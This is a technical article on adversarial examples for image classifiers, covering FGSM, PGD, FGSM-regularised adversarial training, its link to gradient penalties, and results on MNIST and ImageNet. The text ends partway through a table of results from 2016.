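# Training on one-step adversarial examples: the FGSM-regularised loss and its limits

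## Background: adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

The FGSM-regularised loss is an objective for training a classifier to keep its answer when its input changes slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, together with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which finds harmful changes with little computation. The classifier trains on both the clean and the FGSM-perturbed version of each input. Networks trained this way usually withstand FGSM itself. Many of them fail against attacks that take several smaller steps, although some one-step methods produce networks that withstand such attacks for part of their training and then lose the ability. These results depend on what an attack computes and how far that falls short of the worst possible change to the input.

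### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The input is a list of numbers called features. For an image, these are the brightness values of the pixels, three per pixel if the image is in colour. A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear operations, and training adjusts the weights, usually written θ. A final operation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

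The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input x whose true class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which in classification equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*). For example, the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

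Training uses the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction to lower the loss. Backpropagation, which computes this gradient, also computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This second gradient has one number per input feature, such as a pixel, which is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe an attack in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* as the reverse of training, in which the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss.

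### The discovery of 2013

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors reported that accurate neural networks mislabel some images that look the same to a person as ones they label correctly. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. The team used an optimisation routine called L-BFGS to search for a small perturbation that would produce a wrong label while keeping every pixel within its allowed range. Other networks often mislabelled the same images, even when they had a different number of layers or were trained on different images. Kurakin and colleagues point out that random noise does far less harm, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change.

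Szegedy and co-authors also tried to remedy the problem by training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which regularised the network somewhat, meaning that it reduced overfitting to the training set. But each adversarial image needed its own optimisation run with many gradient computations. The weights also change throughout training, so examples that fool the network at one point may not fool it later and need replacing. Goodfellow and colleagues say the approach was impractical at the time because this inner search took so much computation.

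### The perturbation budget and the worst-case loss

An attack needs a limit, because an attacker who could change an image without restriction could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The most common limit is a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single feature may change. If δ is the perturbation added to the original input x, then |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i. The inputs that satisfy this fill a box around x, and all the features may change by the full ε at once.

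The size of the budget depends on the data. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set it at 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10, which contains small colour images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white, researchers have often allowed 0.25 or 0.3 of the range. The budget must be small enough not to change an image's true class. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

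Within the box, the quantity of interest is the worst-case loss:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Mądry and colleagues centre their account on this maximum because a small enough value guarantees that there is no label flip, meaning a change in the predicted class caused by a perturbation within the budget. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below log 2, about 0.69, is small enough, because the true class then has more than half of the probability everywhere in the box. If the worst-case loss exceeds the logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.3 for ten classes, then at some point in the box the true class has less than an equal share of the probability, so another class outranks it and an adversarial example exists. Between these two values, the loss alone does not determine whether one exists. Attacks still use the loss because it changes gradually with the input and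 so has a useful gradient, whereas the predicted label changes only abruptly.

### Why tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that such a small box should contain an image that the network mislabels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause this if the input has many features, whereas early guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Take a single unit whose activation is the weighted sum w·x. Adding δ to the input moves the activation by

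w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

An attacker raises the activation as much as the budget permits by adding ε to each feature with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each feature with a negative weight. Every term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so if the n weights have average size m, the activation rises by εmn. This total grows with the number of features, even though no feature changes by more than ε. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.25 and an average weight size of 0.1, the activation rises by 19.6. If the signs were random and the weights all of equal size, most of the contributions would cancel and the activation would typically move by εm√n, or 0.7. Choosing the signs makes the movement 28 times larger, which is why noise of the same size is a poor attack.

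Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) correct this argument in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointing out that m depends on n. Networks usually begin training with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps the signal at a steady size from layer to layer. A typical weight therefore shrinks like 1/√n and the total effect grows like ε√n, so quadrupling the number of pixels doubles the effect instead of quadrupling it. They proved this square-root growth for a wide class of deep networks at the start of training. In experiments it persisted after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it and eventually removed it.

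### FGSM: the worst case of a linearised loss

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that its usual components behave in nearly linear ways, because engineers choose them to be easy to optimise. This suggested treating the loss itself as linear near x:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The worst case of this simplified loss has an exact solution, by the same reasoning as for the weights. The product g·δ splits into n separate terms gᵢδᵢ. None can exceed ε|gᵢ|, and all of them reach that ceiling together when δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. The attack is therefore

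x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓL is another way of writing g, and sign returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A pixel with a slight influence on the loss moves just as far as a pixel with a large one, since the budget limits each pixel separately and sparing one leaves nothing extra to spend on another. The whole attack costs a single gradient computation, which makes FGSM a one-step attack.

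For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the FGSM formula gives the true worst case, because the loss always rises as the weighted sum moves towards the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. With the same ε on all ten digits, a maxout network (a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) mislabelled 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, a perturbation the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the label of a photograph.

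So the linear approximation is good enough to make deep networks misclassify many inputs. But FGSM can still miss the worst point in the box, because it uses only the slope at x and moves the full distance, however the loss changes along the way. Suppose there is a single feature, ε = 1, and a perturbation δ raises the loss by δ − δ². The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is the same as it was at zero. The largest increase, ¼, is at δ = ½.

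### PGD: many small steps

One fix is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this version of FGSM in 2016. It changes each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step and clips the result to stay within the budget ε. They compared attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the classifier Inception v3. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but increasing ε reduced accuracy little further until it reached 32 levels. A multi-step attack that moved each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability eliminated most correct classifications at fairly small values of ε.

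The standard multi-step attack is now projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it. It starts from a random point in the box and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest point in the box. For a box this is simple: any feature that has drifted more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. In the one-feature example, steps of ¼ from zero lead to ¼ and then to ½, where the slope vanishes and the attack stops at the maximum.

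A real loss may have many peaks, and an attack that only moves uphill will end on whichever peak it reaches from its starting point, which may not be the highest. Random restarts reduce this risk by running PGD from several starting points and keeping the most damaging result. With 100 steps and 20 restarts, PGD requires 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many local maxima of the loss, far apart in the box, but the final losses were close together and had no outliers. They concluded that much higher maxima are hard to find with gradients, but granted that isolated ones might exist.

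For small networks, an exact solver can check how many adversarial examples PGD misses. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) described a network as a set of linear constraints plus an on-or-off choice for each unit, and gave these to a solver that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of test images, and the true figure was 4.38%. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22%, and the true figure was 48.98%. At least on these networks, PGD's error rate is close to the true one at small budgets but can be well below it at large ones. Exact checks do not extend to every network. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation in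 a box is NP-hard for networks with common piecewise-linear units, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with size.

### White-box attacks, transfer attacks and robust accuracy

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient of a network, and hence its weights. An attack computed with full access to the target's weights is a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, an attacker without that access computes the perturbation on a different model and submits the result to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the success of transfer attacks by the linear argument that models trained for the same task arrive at similar weights, and a perturbation only has to point roughly along the target's gradient to work. In one of their tests, a shallow classifier was given examples made for a deep maxout network. Where both models erred, they chose the same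 wrong class 84.6% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial photographs on paper and viewed them through a phone's camera. An app on the phone mislabelled a washing machine, although they had not used the app's model to build the attack.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues' figures for a single CIFAR-10 network show how much it depends on the attack. They trained the network on PGD examples and used a budget of 8/255 throughout.

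| Attack | Model used to compute it | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |
| FGSM | A separately trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |

One could truthfully report this network as 86% or 46% robust, depending on the attack and the perturbation budget, so neither figure means anything unless both are named. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy strictly, as the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the box. Any actual attack gives an upper bound on that number, because it can miss perturbations that would fool the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the related point that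 a defence needs a stated threat model, covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one no experiment could refute the claims made for it.

Careful reports give robust accuracy together with the clean accuracy, the perturbation budget and the attack used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of strong attacks, at a budget of 8/255. If anything, the increase from 45.8% in 2017 understates the progress, because the older figure comes from a weaker attack.

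## 2014: how the FGSM-regularised loss discourages label flips

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the training inputs but does not directly lower it at nearby points. To address this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adding to the objective the loss at one nearby point, chosen by FGSM. FGSM needed little enough computation that they could generate a new adversarial example for every image at every training step.

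### The objective and one training step

For an input x with label y, the FGSM-regularised loss is

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x′, y), where x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the clean input counts towards the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout. This first guess worked well enough that they tried no other value. The perturbed copy keeps the label y, on the assumption that ε is too small to change what the image shows.

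A training step on a small batch of images runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the clean images and backpropagate the loss. This yields its gradient with respect to the weights and also its gradient with respect to the pixels.
2. Take the sign of each pixel's gradient, multiply it by ε and add the result to the image.
3. Run the network on the perturbed images with the original labels, and backpropagate again to get a second gradient with respect to the weights.
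4. Combine the two weight gradients in the proportions α and 1 − α, and move the weights a small distance against the result.

The next step computes new perturbations with the updated weights, so the adversarial examples are always made for the current network. The extra pass roughly doubles the training time, according to *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015).

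Step 3 treats x′ as a fixed input, although x′ depends on the weights through the gradient in step 1. With the sign function, this loses no derivative information. A tiny change to a nonzero number does not change its sign, so a tiny change in the weights normally leaves x′ unchanged. The drawback, which Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged, is that the weight update cannot account for how the attack will change as a result. They also tried attacks with a useful derivative, such as adding the scaled gradient instead of its sign, and let the weight update account for the change in the attack. The regularising effect was much weaker, perhaps because those perturbations were easier to resist.

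### A penalty on the rise in loss

Leaving out θ and y for brevity, the same objective can take the form

L(x) + (1 − α) [L(x′) − L(x)]

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises any rise in the loss from the clean image x to its perturbed copy x′. A label flip makes this penalty large, because the loss at a misclassified point exceeds log 2, or 0.693. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, the loss there is 0.105. A flip at x′ then raises the loss by at least 0.588, which adds at least 0.294 to the objective for that image when α = 0.5. Training can reduce the penalty only by changing the weights so that the loss at x′ is closer to the loss at x.

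Training minimises an average over many images, however. It may leave some flips in place if removing them would raise the loss more elsewhere.

For a small ε, the rise is close to the one that FGSM's linear approximation predicts, ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The objective becomes approximately

L(x) + (1 − α) ε ‖g‖₁

With α = 0.5, the gradient penalty has weight ε/2. In this reading, the FGSM-regularised loss trains the network to classify the images correctly while keeping the loss flat around each one.

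The approximation leaves out a remainder R, the difference between the true rise and the predicted one:

R = L(x′) − L(x) − ε‖g‖₁ = ½ ε² Σᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ Hᵢⱼ + higher-order terms

Here s is the vector of gradient signs, and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to features i and j, the rate at which the slope along one feature changes as the other moves. The expansion assumes that the loss is smooth, but the first expression for R also holds for networks with kinks. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the absolute size of this gap for perturbations in the box to measure local linearity.

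The exact objective is therefore L(x) + (1 − α)(ε‖g‖₁ + R), and training lowers the sum ε‖g‖₁ + R without controlling the two terms separately. The sum is small if the loss is flat around x, but also if the loss climbs steeply from x and drops again before x′, because a large negative R then cancels the large gradient term. Training does produce this second solution in practice. *SORA* (2026) reports milder signs of such curvature. As the FGSM step grows, accuracy changes smoothly but does not keep falling up to the full step, so a shorter step sometimes does more damage.

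A positive R has the opposite effect, since the loss then rises more than the gradient predicts. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) uses a second-order approximation of the loss to derive bounds on the smallest perturbation that flips a label. These bounds shrink as the curvature grows, if the other quantities are fixed. Two networks with equal gradients at x can therefore differ in how easily an attacker flips their labels.

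Another gap, independent of R, is that the objective includes the loss at only two points in the box, the centre and x′. The point x′ is usually one of the 2ⁿ corners of this n-dimensional box. Any effect the objective has elsewhere in the box depends on the loss varying regularly across it.

### Gradient penalties before and after FGSM

Penalties on the input gradient are older than adversarial examples. In 1991 Drucker and LeCun proposed double backpropagation, which penalises the gradient's Euclidean length, hoping that a classifier slightly less sensitive to its input would generalise better. Several later papers showed that the FGSM-regularised loss is closely related to double backpropagation.

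Lyu and colleagues started from the worst-case problem, in which training minimises the largest loss that a bounded perturbation can cause. They replaced the loss by its linear approximation and solved the attacker's half of the problem for a whole family of budgets:

- If the budget limits each feature separately, the best perturbation is FGSM and the penalty is the L1 norm of the gradient.
- If it limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the best perturbation points along the gradient and the penalty is the gradient's Euclidean length, as in double backpropagation.
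- If it limits the sum of all the changes, the attacker spends everything on the most influential feature, and the penalty is the largest entry of the gradient.

Lyu and colleagues preferred the Euclidean version because the L1 norm treats some directions in the input space differently from others. On MNIST, it gave a clean error of 0.78% with a maxout network, against 0.84% for FGSM training, and 0.39% against 0.41% with a convolutional network. These gaps are only six and two images out of 10,000, too few to show that either method is better. They also tested robustness only with Gaussian noise, so their results do not show which penalty prevents more label flips under attack.

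They regarded their training procedure, which held the perturbed input fixed during the weight update, as an approximation to the gradient penalty. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, worked out what such a procedure computes. Gradient descent on a penalty λ‖g‖₁ requires the derivative of an input gradient with respect to the weights. One can estimate it with a finite difference: compute the weight gradient at x and at the shifted input x + φs, where φ is small, subtract the first from the second and divide by φ. Adding λ times this estimate to the clean weight gradient gives

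(1 − λ/φ) × (weight gradient at x) + (λ/φ) × (weight gradient at x + φs)

This is the update in step 4 above, with ε = φ and 1 − α = λ/φ. The 2014 training step is therefore a finite-difference version of gradient descent on the penalised loss. The two match closely only when ε is small enough for the weight gradient to change almost linearly between x and x′.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the correspondence on CIFAR-10. They trained many convolutional networks of the same design, some with an explicit gradient penalty and others on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images, over a range of strengths. Plotted against strength, the curves for gradient norm, accuracy and vulnerability were nearly the same for both methods. The networks also gained protection against PGD. But the attack budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10, and a first-order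 account should work well for perturbations that small. They also found that, as training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, which is another limit of the penalty.

A theorem in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) makes the L1 reading precise in the limit of small budgets. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, trained on an objective closely related to worst-case training. As the number of examples and the network's width grow, and the budget and weight decay shrink at matching rates, the solutions approach a classifier that is optimal on clean data. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest sum of the average L1 norm of its input gradients and a measure of its complexity. Since L1 penalties tend to push many entries close to zero, this would explain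 why the input gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers concentrate on few pixels. The theorem assumes the exact worst case rather than FGSM, and it does not cover a budget as large as ε = 0.25.

### A worked case: logistic regression

In logistic regression the whole calculation fits on a page, because FGSM finds the true worst case. Let the two classes be y = +1 and y = −1, and let the margin be m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classification is correct. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss at x′ is

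log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

and the label flips exactly when m is smaller than ε‖w‖₁.

Two classifiers label the same image, with ε = 0.25. Classifier A has large weights and a comfortable margin, while classifier B has smaller weights and a somewhat smaller margin.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the weights | 10 | 4 |
| Margin on the clean image | 2 | 1.5 |
| Margin after FGSM | −0.5 | 0.5 |
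| Clean loss | 0.127 | 0.201 |
| Loss after FGSM | 0.974 | 0.474 |
| FGSM-regularised loss, α = 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.338 |
| True rise in loss | 0.847 | 0.273 |
| First-order estimate of the rise | 0.298 | 0.182 |
| Clean loss plus half the estimate | 0.276 | 0.293 |

The attack reduces A's margin by 2.5, which flips its label, but reduces B's by only 1, which leaves it positive. Ordinary training would favour A, whose clean loss is lower. The FGSM-regularised loss is lower for B at every α below about 0.87, so this result does not depend on choosing α carefully.

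The last three rows show how much of this result comes from curvature. The first-order estimate captures only about a third of A's true rise, because the logistic loss is nearly flat at a margin of 2 and becomes steeper as the margin falls. Replacing the perturbed loss with the gradient penalty would reverse the ranking, and A, the classifier with the flipped label, would have the lower objective. At a tenth of the budget the estimate is much better, at 0.030 against a true rise of 0.033 for A. The gradient penalty thus describes the FGSM-regularised loss fairly well for small ε, but at ε = 0.25 the full objective can discourage a label flip that the penalty alone would not. This advantage depends on a positive remainder, which logistic regression always has because its loss is convex. In a deep network the remainder may have either sign.

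Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed gradient descent on the perturbed logistic loss alone (α = 0). If some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation, the weights turn towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin as training continues, whatever the constant step size. One of their datasets has two points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both in the same class, with ε = ¼ and no intercept b. Ordinary training approaches weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Because an attacker can reduce the second feature of the first point to zero, adversarial training approaches weights in the ratio 1 to 0, so the second feature no longer affects the classification in the limit. Convergence is extremely slow, with a distance from the final direction of about ln ln t / ln t after t steps, which is still roughly 0.19 after a million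 steps.

### How it differs from L1 weight decay

The norm ‖w‖₁ in the attacked loss looks like L1 weight decay (known as the lasso in statistics), a standard method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep the weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in the FGSM-regularised loss, the term instead reduces the margin inside the logarithm. Its influence therefore fades once the margin is large enough, while the weight decay penalty, which is added outside the logarithm, persists however large the margin becomes.

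Doubling all of B's weights, including the intercept, leaves its decisions unchanged on both clean and perturbed images. Its FGSM-regularised loss falls from 0.338 to 0.181, because the attacked margin grows from 0.5 to 1. With weight decay at a coefficient of 0.25, the total loss instead rises from 1.20 to 2.05, because weight decay penalises the size of the weights, while label flips depend on their size relative to the margin. FGSM training compares less favourably with weight decay when the model cannot fit the data. The margins then stay small, the adversarial term never fades and the training makes the underfitting worse.

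Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, made the comparison precise for single-layer models and large samples. To leading order, training on FGSM examples acts like the lasso with two changes. First, the penalty is multiplied by the average size of the model's errors, so it is weaker when the model fits the data well. Second, training adds a bias unless the positive and negative errors balance across the input space. Zuo regards the first change as an advantage, because theory already favours a penalty proportional to the noise. Setting such a penalty in the ordinary lasso requires knowing the noise level, as *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) notes in presenting adversarial training as an alternative. Zuo leaves open whether the additional bias helps or hurts.

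With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the threat even more. It treats each class's score as if an attacker could change it separately, but a real attacker must use one perturbation for all the classes, and that perturbation rarely aligns with every class's weights. Hidden layers increase the overestimate. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from FGSM training with ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit on clean test images.

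Weight decay can still help against attacks. Ororbia and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST with networks that had three hidden layers, using FGSM examples with ε = 0.1 computed on an unregularised network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on these FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 97.99% | 10.83% |
| L1 weight decay, coefficient 0.001 | 98.41% | 23.28% |
| L1 weight decay, coefficient 0.01 | 97.73% | 74.35% |
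| L1 weight decay, coefficient 0.1 | 93.90% | 72.01% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1 | 98.83% | 94.27% |

A suitable amount of weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. The gradient penalty did considerably better on both measures. By the formula above, its settings are equivalent to FGSM-regularised training with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, so giving the perturbed copy a tenth of the weight was enough to achieve this. When the attacker computed FGSM on the penalised network itself, accuracy was 83.74%. These are all one-step attacks, and the table does not show how any of the networks would perform against PGD.

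### The MNIST results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues' main experiment used a maxout network with dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training. Adding the FGSM-regularised loss with ε = 0.25 lowered the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the layers from 240 to 1,600 units, which without adversarial training led to mild overfitting and an error of 1.14%. They also began using the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean ones had levelled off while the adversarial error had not. Five runs with different random seeds then gave an average test error of 0.782%. This was the best reported figure for methods that do not use the arrangement of the pixels, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

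The effect on adversarial examples was far larger:

| Network under attack | FGSM computed on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | itself | 89.4% |
| FGSM-regularised | itself | 17.9% |
| FGSM-regularised | the ordinary network | 19.6% |
| Ordinary training | the FGSM-regularised network | 40.9% |

Adversarial training removed about four fifths of the errors that FGSM caused. The network's remaining errors were still hard to detect from its confidence, which averaged 81.4% on the perturbed digits it misclassified. Training also made each unit's weights easier to interpret and concentrated them on a more compact part of the image.

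Goodfellow and colleagues expected such gains only from networks with at least one hidden layer. A linear classifier cannot be constant around each training point and still give different answers at different points. A network with enough hidden units can approximate a function that does both, although training may not find it. The researchers also tried perturbing the hidden layers instead of the image. When hidden activations had no upper limit, training made them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. This lowered the penalty without making the network more stable, and they concluded that it was usually better to perturb the input.

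### Random noise and the claimed bound

Training on random points in the box takes less computation than training on FGSM examples, but it had practically no effect on label flips. As controls, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Under FGSM, the two networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise, and their confidence in the wrong answers was above 97%.

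Random changes cancel on average, so the first-order term vanishes, and with it the penalty on the gradient. What remains is of second order. For the uniform noise, the average loss is approximately

L(x) + (ε²/6) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ

so noise training penalises a sum of curvatures and leaves the slope alone. It also spends most of its effort on points that are no harder to classify than the clean image, and some that are easier.

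Goodfellow and colleagues also made the stronger claim that their adversarial training minimises an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise in the box. This is correct for logistic regression, even with α = 0.5. Noise shifts the margin symmetrically, by at most ε‖w‖₁ in either direction. Because the loss is convex in the margin, its average is no more than the mean of its values at the two extremes. The loss is lower than the clean loss at the favourable extreme and equals the FGSM loss at the unfavourable one. The average loss under noise therefore cannot exceed half the clean loss plus half the FGSM loss, which is the training objective.

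For deep networks the claim needs conditions. The largest loss in the box is at least as high as the average, so training on true worst cases alone would give a valid upper bound on the average loss under noise. Mixing in the clean loss can break this bound. If the loss is 0 at x and 1 almost everywhere else in the box, the average under noise is close to 1, but the mixture with α = 0.5 is only 0.5. The bound can also fail because FGSM misses the worst case. Suppose there is a single feature with ε = 1, and a perturbation δ raises the loss by δ + 2δ² − 3δ³. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the rise is zero and the objective equals the clean loss. Uniform noise raises the loss by ⅔ on average, and the loss at δ = −1 is 4 above the clean loss.

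The 2014 figures are evidence that FGSM missed some of the label flips available on the trained network. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network caused the trained network to misclassify 19.6% of the test images, while those computed on the trained network itself caused errors on only 17.9%. If both attacks had the same budget, then at least 1.7% of the images, or 170 of the 10,000, had a label flip within the box that FGSM missed when it used the trained network's own gradient.

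## 2016: ImageNet training, multi-step failure and label leaking

The 2014 results came from small images of handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the same idea to an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into a thousand classes. Training on one-step perturbations made the network more robust to every one-step attack they tried, but left it with almost no robustness to the strongest multi-step attack. They also found that a network trained on FGSM images can classify them more accurately than clean ones, which makes FGSM a flawed test of robustness.

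### The batch loss and the random budget

Kurakin and colleagues trained on 50 machines, each processing batches of 32 images. In every batch they replaced 16 images with perturbed copies and left the other 16 clean. For a batch of m images that includes k perturbed ones, the loss is

[ Σ L(clean images) + λ Σ L(perturbed images) ] / (m − k + λk)

where λ is the weight of a perturbed image relative to a clean one. With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the denominator is 20.8, so the clean images have 16/20.8 of the total weight, or 77%. The 2014 objective included both versions of every image, whereas here each image enters a batch in only one version. Over many random batches this averages out to the 2014 objective with α ≈ 0.77, apart from the choice of attack and the influence that images in a batch have on one another. Only half of the images need the extra gradient computation, so the attack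 adds about half to the cost of ordinary training instead of doubling it.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations by their mean and spread across the current batch, so the images in a batch influence one another. Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalisation for large networks, but found that when it was used, each batch had to contain both clean and perturbed images.

Including more perturbed images in each batch raised accuracy on perturbed images but eventually lowered it on clean ones. With none, accuracy was 78.2% on clean images and 29.7% on perturbed ones at a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255. Four per batch raised accuracy on perturbed images to 65.8% without lowering clean accuracy. Sixteen raised it to 75.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 77.6%. Perturbing all 32 added only 0.4 points on perturbed images and lowered clean accuracy by a further 1.3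 points.

When every training image had the same ε, the network became robust only to perturbations of that size. Kurakin and colleagues therefore drew a separate ε for each image, taking the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, cut off at 16. Small values are the most common, and about seven in ten are below 8. The maximum of 16 is four times the ε that RobustBench now uses for ImageNet.

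Accuracy under the new loss also depended on other forms of regularisation. Switching off dropout or label smoothing (which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty) raised accuracy on perturbed images by 1 to 1.5 points and lowered it on clean images by up to half a point. Reducing the weight decay lowered both accuracies.

### A step towards the least likely class

For their main experiments they replaced FGSM with a variant that does not use the true label. Its target came from their earlier work with printed photographs. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed there that attacks which merely raise the loss often cause uninteresting errors on ImageNet, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They aimed instead for the least likely class, y_LL, to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image. For a photograph of a dog, this might be an aeroplane.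 The one-step version is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The minus sign makes the step lower the loss for this wrong label.

They chose this attack after training networks with several one-step methods for 90,000 steps each and testing most of them with FGSM. At ε = 16, accuracy was 72.2% after training on examples aimed at the least likely class and 72.5% with a randomly chosen class, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training. Training with a method that makes the prediction as uncertain as possible gave 54.8%. Random noise did not help, just as it had not in 2014.

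*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) disagrees with this choice. It argues that training needs strong attacks, and found FGSM more damaging than the steps towards the least likely or a random class. On the undefended Inception v3, however, the least-likely-class step did at least as much damage as FGSM, leaving an accuracy of 27% to 31% at budgets from 2 to 16, compared with 31% to 37% for FGSM.

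### One step against twenty

Kurakin and colleagues tested the trained network with the one-step attack used in training and the two multi-step attacks from their earlier paper, each of which takes 20 steps when ε = 16. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps, and the other multi-step attack moves towards the least likely class. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the true class has the highest score.

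| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
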